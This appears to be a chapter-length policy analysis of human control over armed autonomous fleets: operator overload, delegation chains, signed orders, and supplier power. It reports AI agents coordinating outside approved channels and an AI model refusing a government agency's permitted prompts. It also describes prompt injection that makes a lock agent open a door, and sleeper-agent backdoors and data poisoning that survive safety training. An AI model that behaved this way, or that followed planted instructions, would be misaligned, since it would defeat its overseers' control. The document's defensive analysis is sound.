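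The cars coped for the first few hours and passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their normal number, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that it suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

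People had to retrieve the cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. (Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops rather than cars.) Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff who called the company's hotline for emergency services had to queue as well. They made 31 calls, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

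Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is usually enough because the workers only answer requests, rather than watching the cars continuously. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 140 a minute. If 829 cars all asked at once, the last would wait about six minutes, and it might have to ask again at the next traffic light without power. Some of the stalled cars were also blocking one another, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, so answering requests in the order they arrived would not necessarily have cleared a street.

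Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports his view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and only began adapting them to its current size after the power cut.

Jamming, smoke or a new kind of decoy could have the same effect on an armed fleet. If all 1,000 machines in the example sent a request at once, each operator would receive 20, and the last machine would wait ten minutes for an answer. To predict such a failure, an inspector needs to know how often machines send requests. Seven driverless-vehicle companies refused to disclose this for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on their remote staff by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A state that buys armed machines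 should require this disclosure in the contract.

### Approving without checking

An operator with 20 requests waiting can clear them in a minute by approving them all. Haste is only one cause of automation bias, the tendency to approve what a machine proposes without checking it properly. Verbruggen warns that operators on "mental autopilot" neglect doubts and conflicting evidence, and notes that supervising machines can bore people until their attention drifts. A reliable machine may make this worse, because after 500 correct proposals, checking the next one seems pointless. Operators who approve proposals without proper checks fulfil any legal duty of human judgement only formally.

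Approval times can reveal when an operator is approving requests without checking them. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and an operator usually approves in three, the operator is probably not checking. Another warning sign is that hard cases take no longer than easy ones. If approvals get faster as the queue grows, the operator probably has too many machines. Slow approvals are weak evidence of checking, since the operator may have been looking at something else.

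Rejection rates are useful only alongside the machine's error rate. Suppose a later review finds that 5% of the proposals were wrong, but the operator rejected only 0.5%. Even if every rejection was correct, nine out of ten errors got through. If nobody knows the error rate, a supervisor can plant proposals that are known to be wrong, with the machines blocked from acting on them, and count how many the operator catches. This takes many planted errors, because an operator who misses one in eight would still catch 20 out of 20 about 7% of the time.

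Automation bias also distorts the staffing calculation, because operators who trust the machines too much approve requests faster. An operator who approves each request in three seconds appears able to handle requests from 200 machines. A commander who used logged approval times to set the number of machines per operator would therefore assign the most machines to the operators who checked requests least.

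Designers should not rely on the machine to catch a careless answer, either. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker, although Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice.

### Reducing the load

The simplest remedy is to hire more operators. A fleet of 1,000 machines could have 100 operators directing ten each instead of five directing 200 each, which would also mean more people who could refuse an unlawful order. But operators who share a swarm have to coordinate. In OFFSET's largest shift, with 140 real vehicles, two commanders divided the town between them. One never reached overload. The team did not measure the other's workload, but that commander reported feeling busier, partly from having to explain actions that might conflict with the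 first commander's.

Adding staff is a poor way to handle a surge like Waymo's. Answering 1,000 simultaneous requests within two minutes would take 250 operators, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

Approving requests as a group takes much less work than approving them one by one. Waymo can now tell its cars about a regional power cut so that they need not send a request about each dark traffic light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This works because the power cut explains every dark light in the area. A single fact rarely applies to a whole group of targets in the same way. An operator who approves five drones to hit the same tank is judging only one target, but a single approval to attack a column of 20 vehicles would include any ambulance in it. Operators should group requests only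 when the same fact settles all of them.

Tighter tasks prevent many requests. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, describe this as anticipatory oversight, in which the operator sets constraints before the machines start making decisions. If the delegation allows a drone to attack only tanks in one valley, the drone does not need to send a request about a truck. If each machine sends half as many requests, one operator can answer requests from twice as many machines.

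Constraints set beforehand will make the machines pass up some legitimate targets, and may be out of date by the time they matter. OFFSET's commanders worked from mission plans prepared in advance. One said that running a plan took little effort but that there was no real way to amend it when new threats appeared. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich think critical missions should ideally also have someone supervising in real time.

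Machine assistants can merge duplicate requests, put urgent ones first or warn of a surge, as Waymo's software now does. Adams and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which a system estimated a person's workload and reassigned tasks when the workload was too high or too low. An assistant that recommends answers is riskier, because the operator has to trust one more machine. If it runs the same recognition software as the drones, it will probably confirm their mistakes. Whoever controls the assistant could also hide requests from the operators, so the assistant needs as much protection as the software on the weapons.

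The commanders of the 1,000-machine fleet would do best to start with more tightly defined tasks and group approval, which leave operators more time for the remaining decisions. They could begin with no more than ten machines per operator. They should raise that number only after the operators catch the planted errors in an exercise where the radio links fail and every machine sends a request at once.

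## Passing authority down the chain

Operators can safely leave routine decisions to machines only if somebody has set clear limits on what the machines may do. A delegation sets those limits by granting part of one person's authority to a person or machine lower in the chain. Unlike an order, it does not require the recipient to use that authority. For example, an operator with authority to attack tanks in a valley may finish a shift without attacking any.

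Most recent technical work on delegation concerns software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks such as sending email and hand parts of those tasks to other agents. Its delegation rules apply fairly well to armed machines, but its tests are much weaker evidence about such machines.

### What a delegation contains

A delegation covering part of an armed fleet should state:

- who grants the authority and who receives it
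- which machines it covers, by serial number
- which actions the recipient may take or order, and against which targets
- where the recipient may use it, and until when
- any conditions, and any limit on ammunition
- whether the recipient may pass it on, to whom, and how many further times

*SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for government software agents, records most of these things, along with the task's purpose in plain language. Each record also contains a digital fingerprint of the one above it, so an inspector can follow the chain back to its start, which must be a human. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also requires the chain to start with a human. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) would add how often the recipient must report progress and what qualifications it needs. An operator might qualify by passing the exercise with planted errors.

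The entries have to be specific enough for software to check. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) requires a grant to include its actual terms, not just a name for them. If a grant contains only the name "border defence package", anyone who edits that package's definition changes the authority of everyone who holds it. Anything the grant omits or leaves unclear should count as forbidden.

### The narrowing rule

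Nobody should be able to pass on more authority than they hold. Suppose a commander holds a grant P (the parent) and uses it to make a grant C (the child) for an operator. C is valid only if:

- Machines(C) ⊆ Machines(P), and likewise for actions, targets and area
- End time(C) ≤ End time(P)
- Budget(C) ≤ Remaining budget(P)
- Restrictions(C) ⊇ Restrictions(P)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and ⊇ means "contains". *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, has similar conditions on permissions, scope, time and budget. The condition on restrictions follows *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), in which a recipient must keep every prohibition it inherits and may add more.

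*Access Control for Agentic AI* proves that authority cannot grow along a chain that follows such a rule. If all the operator's machines are also the commander's, and all the commander's are also the top authority's, then all the operator's are also the top authority's. The same argument works for any number of steps, as long as software checks the terms at each one.

The table shows how the rule applies to the fleet of 1,000. The operator's software makes one of the 20 machines the lead, and the lead divides tasks among the other 19.

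| | Top authority to commander | Commander to operator | Operator to lead machine | Lead machine to one other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 200 | 20 of the 200 | The same 20 | 1 |
| Actions | Survey, jam radios, attack | Survey, attack | Assign surveys and attacks | One survey or attack |
| Targets | Enemy tanks and missile launchers | Enemy tanks | Six tanks the operator has identified | One of the six |
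| Area | One region | One valley | The same valley | 1 km around the tank |
| Time | 30 days | One eight-hour shift | Two hours | Ten minutes |
| Missiles | 400 | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Further steps allowed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the lead machine detects a seventh tank, it cannot add the tank to the list, but it can report the tank to the operator, who can add it because the operator's own grant covers all enemy tanks in the valley. If the machine detects a missile launcher, the operator needs a new grant from the commander. If a tank drives out of the region, even the commander lacks the authority to pursue it and has to ask the top authority.

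Budgets need more care than the other entries because several people draw on the same one. If the commander gave each of ten operators 50 missiles, each grant would be below the limit of 400, but the total would be 500. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the total of all simultaneous grants stay within what remains of the parent's budget. Use also adds up over time. With three shifts a day, the commander makes 900 grants to operators in 30 days, and 400 missiles would cover only 20 of those grants if each operator fired a full allowance.

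A shared count also needs working radio links. If the 20 machines lose contact with one another, none of them can track how many of the six missiles are left. The safest remedy is to assign the missiles to particular machines beforehand, although one machine may then run out while another has a missile it cannot use.

Comparing descriptions of targets is harder than comparing numbers. "Tracked vehicles" may look narrower than "enemy military vehicles", but it also includes farmers' bulldozers. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) leaves it to the designers in each field to define which descriptions count as narrower. An army would need a fixed list of target types, showing which types include which others, before its software could apply the narrowing rule to targets.

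Designers also have to choose what happens when someone tries to grant too much authority. In Muruaga's system, the infrastructure grants only what both the parent's authority and the recipient's role allow. *AGENTCAP* (2026) treats a request that would widen authority as malformed, so no grant results. Rejection seems better for weapons, as long as the software tells the commander why. If the software silently trimmed the grant, an operator might discover during an attack that some of the expected authority was missing.

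### Depth limits, conditions and group grants

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation. Full delegation lets the recipient do everything the giver can do, which is hard to justify for any armed machine. Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, as every grant in the table does. The other four types set how far down the chain authority can pass, the circumstances in which it applies, how long it lasts, and how many people must agree to it.

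A depth limit caps the number of further steps in the chain. With a limit of zero, the recipient cannot pass the authority on. With a limit of one, it can, but the next recipient cannot. This limit is needed even with the narrowing rule, because authority can shrink a little at each step and still pass through 20 machines, any of which might be faulty. *AGENTCAP* adds rules on which types of agent may delegate to which. Such a rule could let operators delegate to lead machines while preventing lead machines from appointing other lead machines.

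Tomašev and colleagues propose a related stopping point called a liability firebreak. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get renewed authority from a human. A drone cannot pay damages or go to prison, so only the second option makes sense for it.

A conditional grant applies only while certain facts hold. The operator might, for example, have authority to attack only while the drones' thermal cameras are working. If a camera fails, the authority becomes dormant but does not end, and the operator can use it again once the camera works. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) likewise distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use. Wherever possible, a separate component should check the facts, because if a drone's own software reports whether its camera is good enough, a fault in that software could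 unlock the weapon.

Time limits are the simplest condition. A lease is a grant that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. Under the narrowing rule, an operator who starts an eight-hour shift four hours before the commander's 30 days run out has authority for only four hours.

A group grant requires joint approval, such as three votes from a panel of five. The grant must specify whether the panel approves each order or only the delegation itself. Ibrahim and Li suggest checking the approvals before the delegation takes effect. Three members could then approve a 30-day grant and have no say in how the commander used it. That is reasonable for a routine patrol but not for armed machines in the capital, where each order should need the panel's approval. The commander must also not be able to drop the joint-approval condition when passing the authority on. The narrowing rule prevents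 this if the condition counts as a restriction.

### Asking, commanding, executing and overriding

Authority over a machine consists of several separate rights. The right to ask lets someone send a request that the recipient may refuse. The right to command lets them send an instruction that the recipient must follow, within its limits. The right to execute lets a machine perform the action, and the right to override lets someone interrupt what a machine is already doing. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) separates these rights in a design for robot fleets and specifies whether each request must be recorded.

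An unarmed scout drone that detects a tank near another operator's armed drones needs the right to request a strike. If it also had the right to command one, an enemy who captured the scout could fire the other operator's missiles. If the scout could override the armed drones' existing orders, the enemy could also pull them away from a bridge they were defending. Qin and colleagues therefore treat overriding as an exception that a designer can rule out or reserve for emergencies.

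The right to assign work should be separate from the right to do it, partly because an agent can be good at a task but a poor judge of who else should do it. Also, if the lead machine passed on its own authority to attack, the operator would have to give it that authority first, and a faulty lead machine could use it. It is safer for the operator to authorise each of the 20 machines to attack the six identified tanks, but only on an assignment from the lead machine. A machine would then need both the operator's authorisation and the lead machine's assignment to attack. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction with "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions that an agent may grant to others.

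The power to switch a machine off can belong to someone with no authority to direct it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, separates an agent's mandate to act for someone from its owner's power to shut it down. In an armed fleet of 20 machines, a safety officer could have the power to ground them all but not to send any of them anywhere.

If A has authority over B, and B has authority over C, A does not necessarily have authority over C. Suppose one operator is allowed to ask a second for camera images, and the second is allowed to ask a missile battery to fire. If rights passed along the chain automatically, the first operator could ask the battery to fire, even though nobody had decided to allow it. Qin and colleagues avoid this by requiring a separate check of every link.

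The same principle applies between ranks if machines accept orders only from their own commander and operators, not directly from the top authority. That safeguard slows command, and a commander's death could leave 200 machines without orders until a successor takes over. Machines should not gain authority by default in such an emergency, and in Qin and colleagues' design, a failure never creates new authority.

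Qin and colleagues tested their design in simulation, mostly with four robots doing jobs such as carrying packages through locked doors. Runs averaged 1.04 conflicts over authority, against 3.79 under a central controller, and the robots completed about as many tasks (93% against 94%). The central controller was faster at reassigning work after a failure. The evidence is modest because Qin and colleagues built the rival systems themselves, used no more than 16 robots, and assumed that every radio message arrived. They also concede that leaving so much to individual robots may be counterproductive in military operations.

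### The confused deputy

Giving machines separate rights is of little use if a machine with few rights can get one with more rights to act for it. N. Hardy named this failure the confused deputy in a 1988 article, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an office agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no right to open the personnel database, but the agent does, and it wrongly uses its own access to answer.

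*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates the failure with a smart lock. A malicious search agent with no control over the front door sent a message that led the lock's agent to open it. An attacker could do the same through an honest search agent by planting the instruction in text the agent would retrieve.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider agents based on language models especially prone to this, because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. The report recommends narrowing authority at each step and checking it again before every privileged action. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that the common standard for connecting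 agents to tools describes how to use a tool but does not establish that the use is authorised.

A strict remedy would be to let the armed machine do only what both it and the requester have the right to do. This works for salaries, but it would stop unarmed scouts from calling for a strike, which armies need them to do. A better rule for weapons is to treat the scout's message only as information about a target and to require permission to attack from a person whose own grant covers that target. The armed machine would then check that the scout may send requests, that an operator has approved the target, and that its own grant is still valid.

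### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Checking each action separately misses harm that comes from a combination. Muruaga's main example is an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send email outside the company. Neither permission is a problem by itself, but together they let the agent leak the documents. In an armed fleet, one operator might have authority to close roads for a convoy, another to jam radios during an exercise, and a third to guard a government building. If all three do so in the same district on the same night, the result looks like a coup.

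Muruaga's remedy is to keep a list of forbidden combinations of actions and a record of what the agent has already done. If the list forbids combining reading a confidential document with sending outside email, the system blocks the email once the agent has read the document. The list can also include longer sequences.

The list has to be complete. In a standard set of 544 attempted data thefts, the full list stopped every one, but after Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% succeeded. The same test set has 510 attacks that cause harm more directly, and 60.4% of those succeeded even with the full list, because they needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. In a separate test, agents also completed fewer of their legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve blocked actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

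The record covers only one agent session at a time, which is a more serious limitation for a fleet. Someone who knew exactly how the system worked designed 24 attacks, and the only one that succeeded was split across two sessions. The three operators in the coup example would succeed in the same way because each has a separate record. A fleet therefore needs a common record that covers every operator and goes back at least as far as the longest grant. Even that would capture only the channels its designers know about, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents in an evaluation had coordinated outside approved channels.

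### Orders that change meaning on the way down

An order can go wrong even if every grant follows the narrowing rule. Suppose the top authority wants to keep a bridge open for refugees. The commander tells an operator to secure the bridge, the operator tells the lead machine to stop vehicles approaching it, and the machines block the refugees' buses. No one exceeded their authority, and each instruction was more specific than the one before.

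Small losses of meaning add up as an order passes down a chain. If each of four steps preserves the order's purpose 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the purpose reaches the end only about 81% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any instruction that does not break a clear rule, so a misunderstanding can pass quickly down a long chain. They want agents to stop and ask about an instruction that is permissible but ambiguous. But too many questions would overload the operator, so machines should save them for cases where a wrong guess could do serious harm.

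False information can spread in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe four AI agents organising an event in mid-2025. One of them invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading between the agents. A false marker on a swarm's shared map could have the same effect, with each machine treating it as confirmation from the others.

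The simplest protection is to send the original purpose down the chain unchanged with each new instruction. *SentinelAgent*'s records have a place for it. If the lead machine had received the words "keep the bridge open for refugees", its software might have detected the conflict. An operator could also require the lead machine to send back its plan before acting, much as Sherman did for Grant. For shared maps and files, Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each entry and on what evidence.

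### What researchers have tested

The basic checks on a chain of grants work in software and are fast. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report on the cA2A system that covers 5,400 generated delegation chains and gives a checking time of about 0.22 milliseconds per step. Muruaga ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all came out as intended. Ibrahim and Li proved that their system gives an agent access only if a human with the same access began the chain. In their tests on artificial data with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, the typical check took under seven milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a good reason to leave these checks out of a weapon.

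Other parts are still proposals. Ibrahim and Li only sketch how their system would handle depth limits and group approval. *AESP* (2026), a design for payments between agents, points out that Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework without an implementation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that several early designs agree on narrowing authority at each step, but regards this as an intuition shared by a few sources rather than a settled consensus.

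None of these tests involved weapons or jammed radio links. Muruaga's system sends every action through a central gateway and blocks the action if the gateway cannot record it. That is sensible in an office, but an enemy could disable a whole swarm by jamming its link to the gateway. An armed machine would need to store its grants of authority on board and check its own actions against them. It would have no record of what the other machines had done since it lost contact. Before buying such a fleet, a state should test whether 20 machines that cannot reach one another still stay within their shared limits.

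## Making sure no one else can command the machines

Limits on a grant of authority achieve little if an enemy can forge the grant. Each of the 1,000 machines therefore has to check for itself, often without a link to headquarters, that an order comes from someone authorized to give it. Some people outside the chain of command also have power over the machines through the software or the network, and checking orders will not stop them.

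### How a machine checks an order

Suppose an operator orders a drone to survey a valley. The operator's control station uses a private key, which is a long secret number, to compute a digital signature from the exact text of the order. The drone checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to make signatures. If anyone changes a single character of the order on the way, the check fails.

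The drone also needs to know that the public key belongs to an operator with authority over it. It learns this from certificates, which are signed statements of who owns a key and what that person may do. The drone leaves the factory with only the top authority's public key. When an order arrives with its certificates, the drone confirms that:

- the operator's key signed the order
- the commander's key signed the operator's certificate
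- the top authority's key signed the commander's certificate
- that last key is the one stored in the drone

An enemy could still record a genuine order and transmit it again. If an operator orders 20 drones to fly home on Monday, a recording of that order would still carry a valid signature during an attack on Tuesday. Each order therefore includes a higher number than the last, and the drones ignore any order whose number is not higher than that of the last order they accepted. This counter fails if the enemy jams the original order and plays the recording before the next order arrives, because the drones have never received that number. Orders also need an expiry time, and the drones need clocks that the enemy cannot reset.

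The keys need protection from anyone who gets hold of the equipment. A control station can keep its private key in a chip that makes signatures but never releases the key, so a thief has to take the chip, which the owner may notice. The drone's copy of the top authority's public key isn't secret, but it must be impossible to replace, because an enemy who replaced it would become that drone's top authority. The drone's protected chip should also store the counter. Otherwise the drone might lose its count when it loses power, and accept old orders again.

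A valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key. The operator may have been forced to sign, or the order may be a crime. A key also doesn't show what software a machine is running. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a software agent keeps its registered identity while someone swaps the AI model behind it for a malicious one. The paper's design ties each agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and checks whether its behaviour still fits. It leaves out protected hardware so that it will work on ordinary computers. That is a poor compromise for armed machines, because an enemy will capture some of them and take them apart.

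### One key for the fleet or one for each machine

The simplest design gives every control station and machine the same secret key for issuing and checking orders. One message can then reach the whole fleet, but an enemy who extracts the key from a single wreck can command every other machine. Security researchers have found this flaw in commercial robots, where a secret learned from one unit worked on others.

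| Design | What an enemy can do with the keys from one captured machine | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| One secret key for the whole fleet | Give orders to the other 999, and pose as any of them | Replace the key in every machine |
| A separate secret key for each machine | Pose as that machine | Cancel one key |
| Signed orders, with a separate key for each machine's own reports | Pose as that machine | Cancel one key |

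An enemy could steal more from a control station under the second design than under the third, although the two look equally safe in the table. In the second, the station must hold the secret key of every machine it directs, while in the third it holds only the operator's own private key, which is useless outside that operator's grant. The third design also lets an operator send one signed order to all 20 machines instead of a separate order to each.

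Suppose a fleet of cheap drones loses ten a day, and the enemy extracts a working key from one wreck in every hundred. After 30 days there is a 95% chance that the enemy has at least one key. If all the drones share a key, the enemy can then probably command the fleet. If each drone has its own key, the enemy can pose as three drones on average, which is still a nuisance because it can send false reports and requests in their names.

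Losing a lead machine is worse because it must hold a key that lets it give orders to others. Under the narrow grant described earlier, an enemy who captured one could send the other 19 machines on pointless surveys, or to attack any of six identified tanks, for up to two hours. The enemy would gain little from attacks on its own tanks. It would gain much more by capturing a lead machine with authority to choose targets.

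### Coded locks and the two-person rule

Militaries faced the problem of stolen nuclear weapons long before that of stolen drones. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which were on allied bases. These locks prevented anyone who seized a weapon from detonating it without a code that the Americans kept elsewhere. Later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

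These locks work only if the code stays secret and can be received when needed, and both conditions would apply to drones. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force had for years set a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. American submarine missiles went without such locks throughout the Cold War because a submerged crew might be unable to receive the code. Jammed drones might also be unable to receive it.

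A drone's lock should probably disable its weapon but not its ability to fly, so that a drone without a code can still return. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying several times a day, would need thousands of codes a day. Only software could distribute that many, and whoever controlled the software could unlock the whole fleet.

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its codes. Each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects well against one rogue or unstable officer but poorly against an unlawful order from above, since both officers answer to the same superiors. It also does not bind the US president, who can order a launch alone.

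Several people can also neglect the same check. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and nobody realised the warheads were missing for about 36 hours.

Applying the rule to every drone order would double the number of machines each operator has to direct, because the 50 operators would work in pairs and each pair would have 40 machines. The rule is better suited to rare acts that affect the whole fleet, such as replacing the top authority's key or installing new software.

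The locks in Europe also gave the United States a veto over its allies' use of the bombs. An allied air force might own the aircraft, train the pilot and decide to fight, but the bomb would not work unless the Americans supplied the code. For the Americans this was the purpose of the lock, but an ally losing a war might have seen it differently.

### Control from outside the chain of command

Machines usually accept new software if it carries their maker's signature. New software can change anything, including the part that checks orders, so whoever holds the maker's signing key can in practice override the top authority. In the example, perhaps none of the 56 people in charge of the fleet knows who holds that key.

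The remedy is to make the machines reject any update that the state has not also signed. This adds no protection unless officials check each update before signing, so they need the source code and enough staff to test it. They should also install each update on a few machines first, because an update can do widespread damage by accident. Microsoft estimates that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

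A network provider can stop orders from arriving, even though it cannot forge a signed one. In September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Elon Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink satellite coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people familiar with the command. This account comes from a Reuters investigation, carried by Deccan Herald as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). SpaceX disputed the reporting.

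Brovko reports in *Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off* that engineers deactivated at least a hundred Starlink terminals, which disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units lost a link that helped them aim, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Sea drones depend on the same antennas, which operators use to steer them and to classify targets on video, according to Sidharth Kaushal in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). If the link fails, a drone can therefore keep moving without a human to steer it or judge its targets.

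If the account is right, an executive with no military rank affected a battle within hours, and better signatures would not have helped. A fleet needs a second network under different ownership, and the fleet's owner has to test that the machines can switch to it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An AI supplier's power is harder to define than a network provider's, and two US courts ruled differently on it within a month. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and officials then ordered the removal of its products within 180 days.

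Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He feared Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and described the model as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for any exception to its restrictions, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Hegseth said at a February meeting that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it.

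Anthropic replied that it had no means of interfering. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it was undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and cannot see what users ask it. The order also found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

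On 27 August the California court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was arguing mainly that it did not trust the company.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority responded to the point about the missing off switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deceptive sabotage, not for a company that openly enforces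 its contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her, but CCIA is a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, given its record in three earlier cases. As of November, the case was still open and the second designation still stood.

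The courts disagreed about the law much more than about the technology. Neither court found that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model, and nobody disputes that a supplier influences the next version. That influence can cause problems without any sabotage. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Testing before deployment should catch most refusals like these. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model, and the California court noted that the government's evidence did not explain why this testing would be insufficient. Testing would be much less reliable against a supplier trying to hide something.

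### Who should be able to stop the machines

In June 2026, while both cases were in progress, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. One clause, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), tells agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade AI that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to do this through "contractual clauses or other means". The other means matter most, because a supplier that faces contractual penalties for using an off switch can still use it.

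NSPM-11 conflicts with Forethought's proposal that suppliers enforce their terms of service by technical means to guard against coups. A supplier with that power could ground a usurper's drones, but also a lawful army's in the middle of a battle.

A live off switch controlled by a supplier seems a bad safeguard even against a coup. The supplier's staff might misuse it, and hackers or a foreign government might take it over. A leader planning a coup could also threaten the supplier's contracts beforehand. Anthropic's restrictions would have been an even weaker safeguard, since a leader willing to break the law would hardly have hesitated to breach a contract.

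Limits that a supplier builds in openly before the sale are less dangerous to a lawful army. Commanders know in advance what the machines will not do, and can buy other machines if they object. But such limits cannot cover every situation, so a state may still want someone outside the chain of command to be able to say no.

A court is a better holder of that power than a company. The machines could require a court's signature before they fly armed over the state's own cities. This requirement would not affect a battle abroad. NSPM-11 appears to allow it, since a court is neither a commercial entity nor an adversary. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, uses broader wording, under which no entity, "commercial or otherwise", may disable such systems without prior approval. On that reading, a court could hold a veto only if the government had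 agreed to it beforehand.

### Secret loyalties

A supplier could also make machines that pass every test and later serve someone else. Forethought compares a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, but adds that a few compromised systems could produce a whole workforce of them. In its main scenario, the head of an AI company has replaced most employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation then does the same to the next, until some of the systems are running military robots.

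Checks on orders offer no protection against a machine with a secret loyalty, because it does not need a forged order to act. It could respond to something in its surroundings while still rejecting every false signature. The records would never show that the person it serves had commanded it.

Researchers have demonstrated the basic elements of a hidden loyalty in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues planted hidden behaviours that survived standard safety training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues found that about 250 corrupted documents could plant a simple trigger in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce nonsense, which is far from loyalty to a person. But the result suggests that larger training sets do not reduce the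 danger, and that someone outside the company could plant a trigger.

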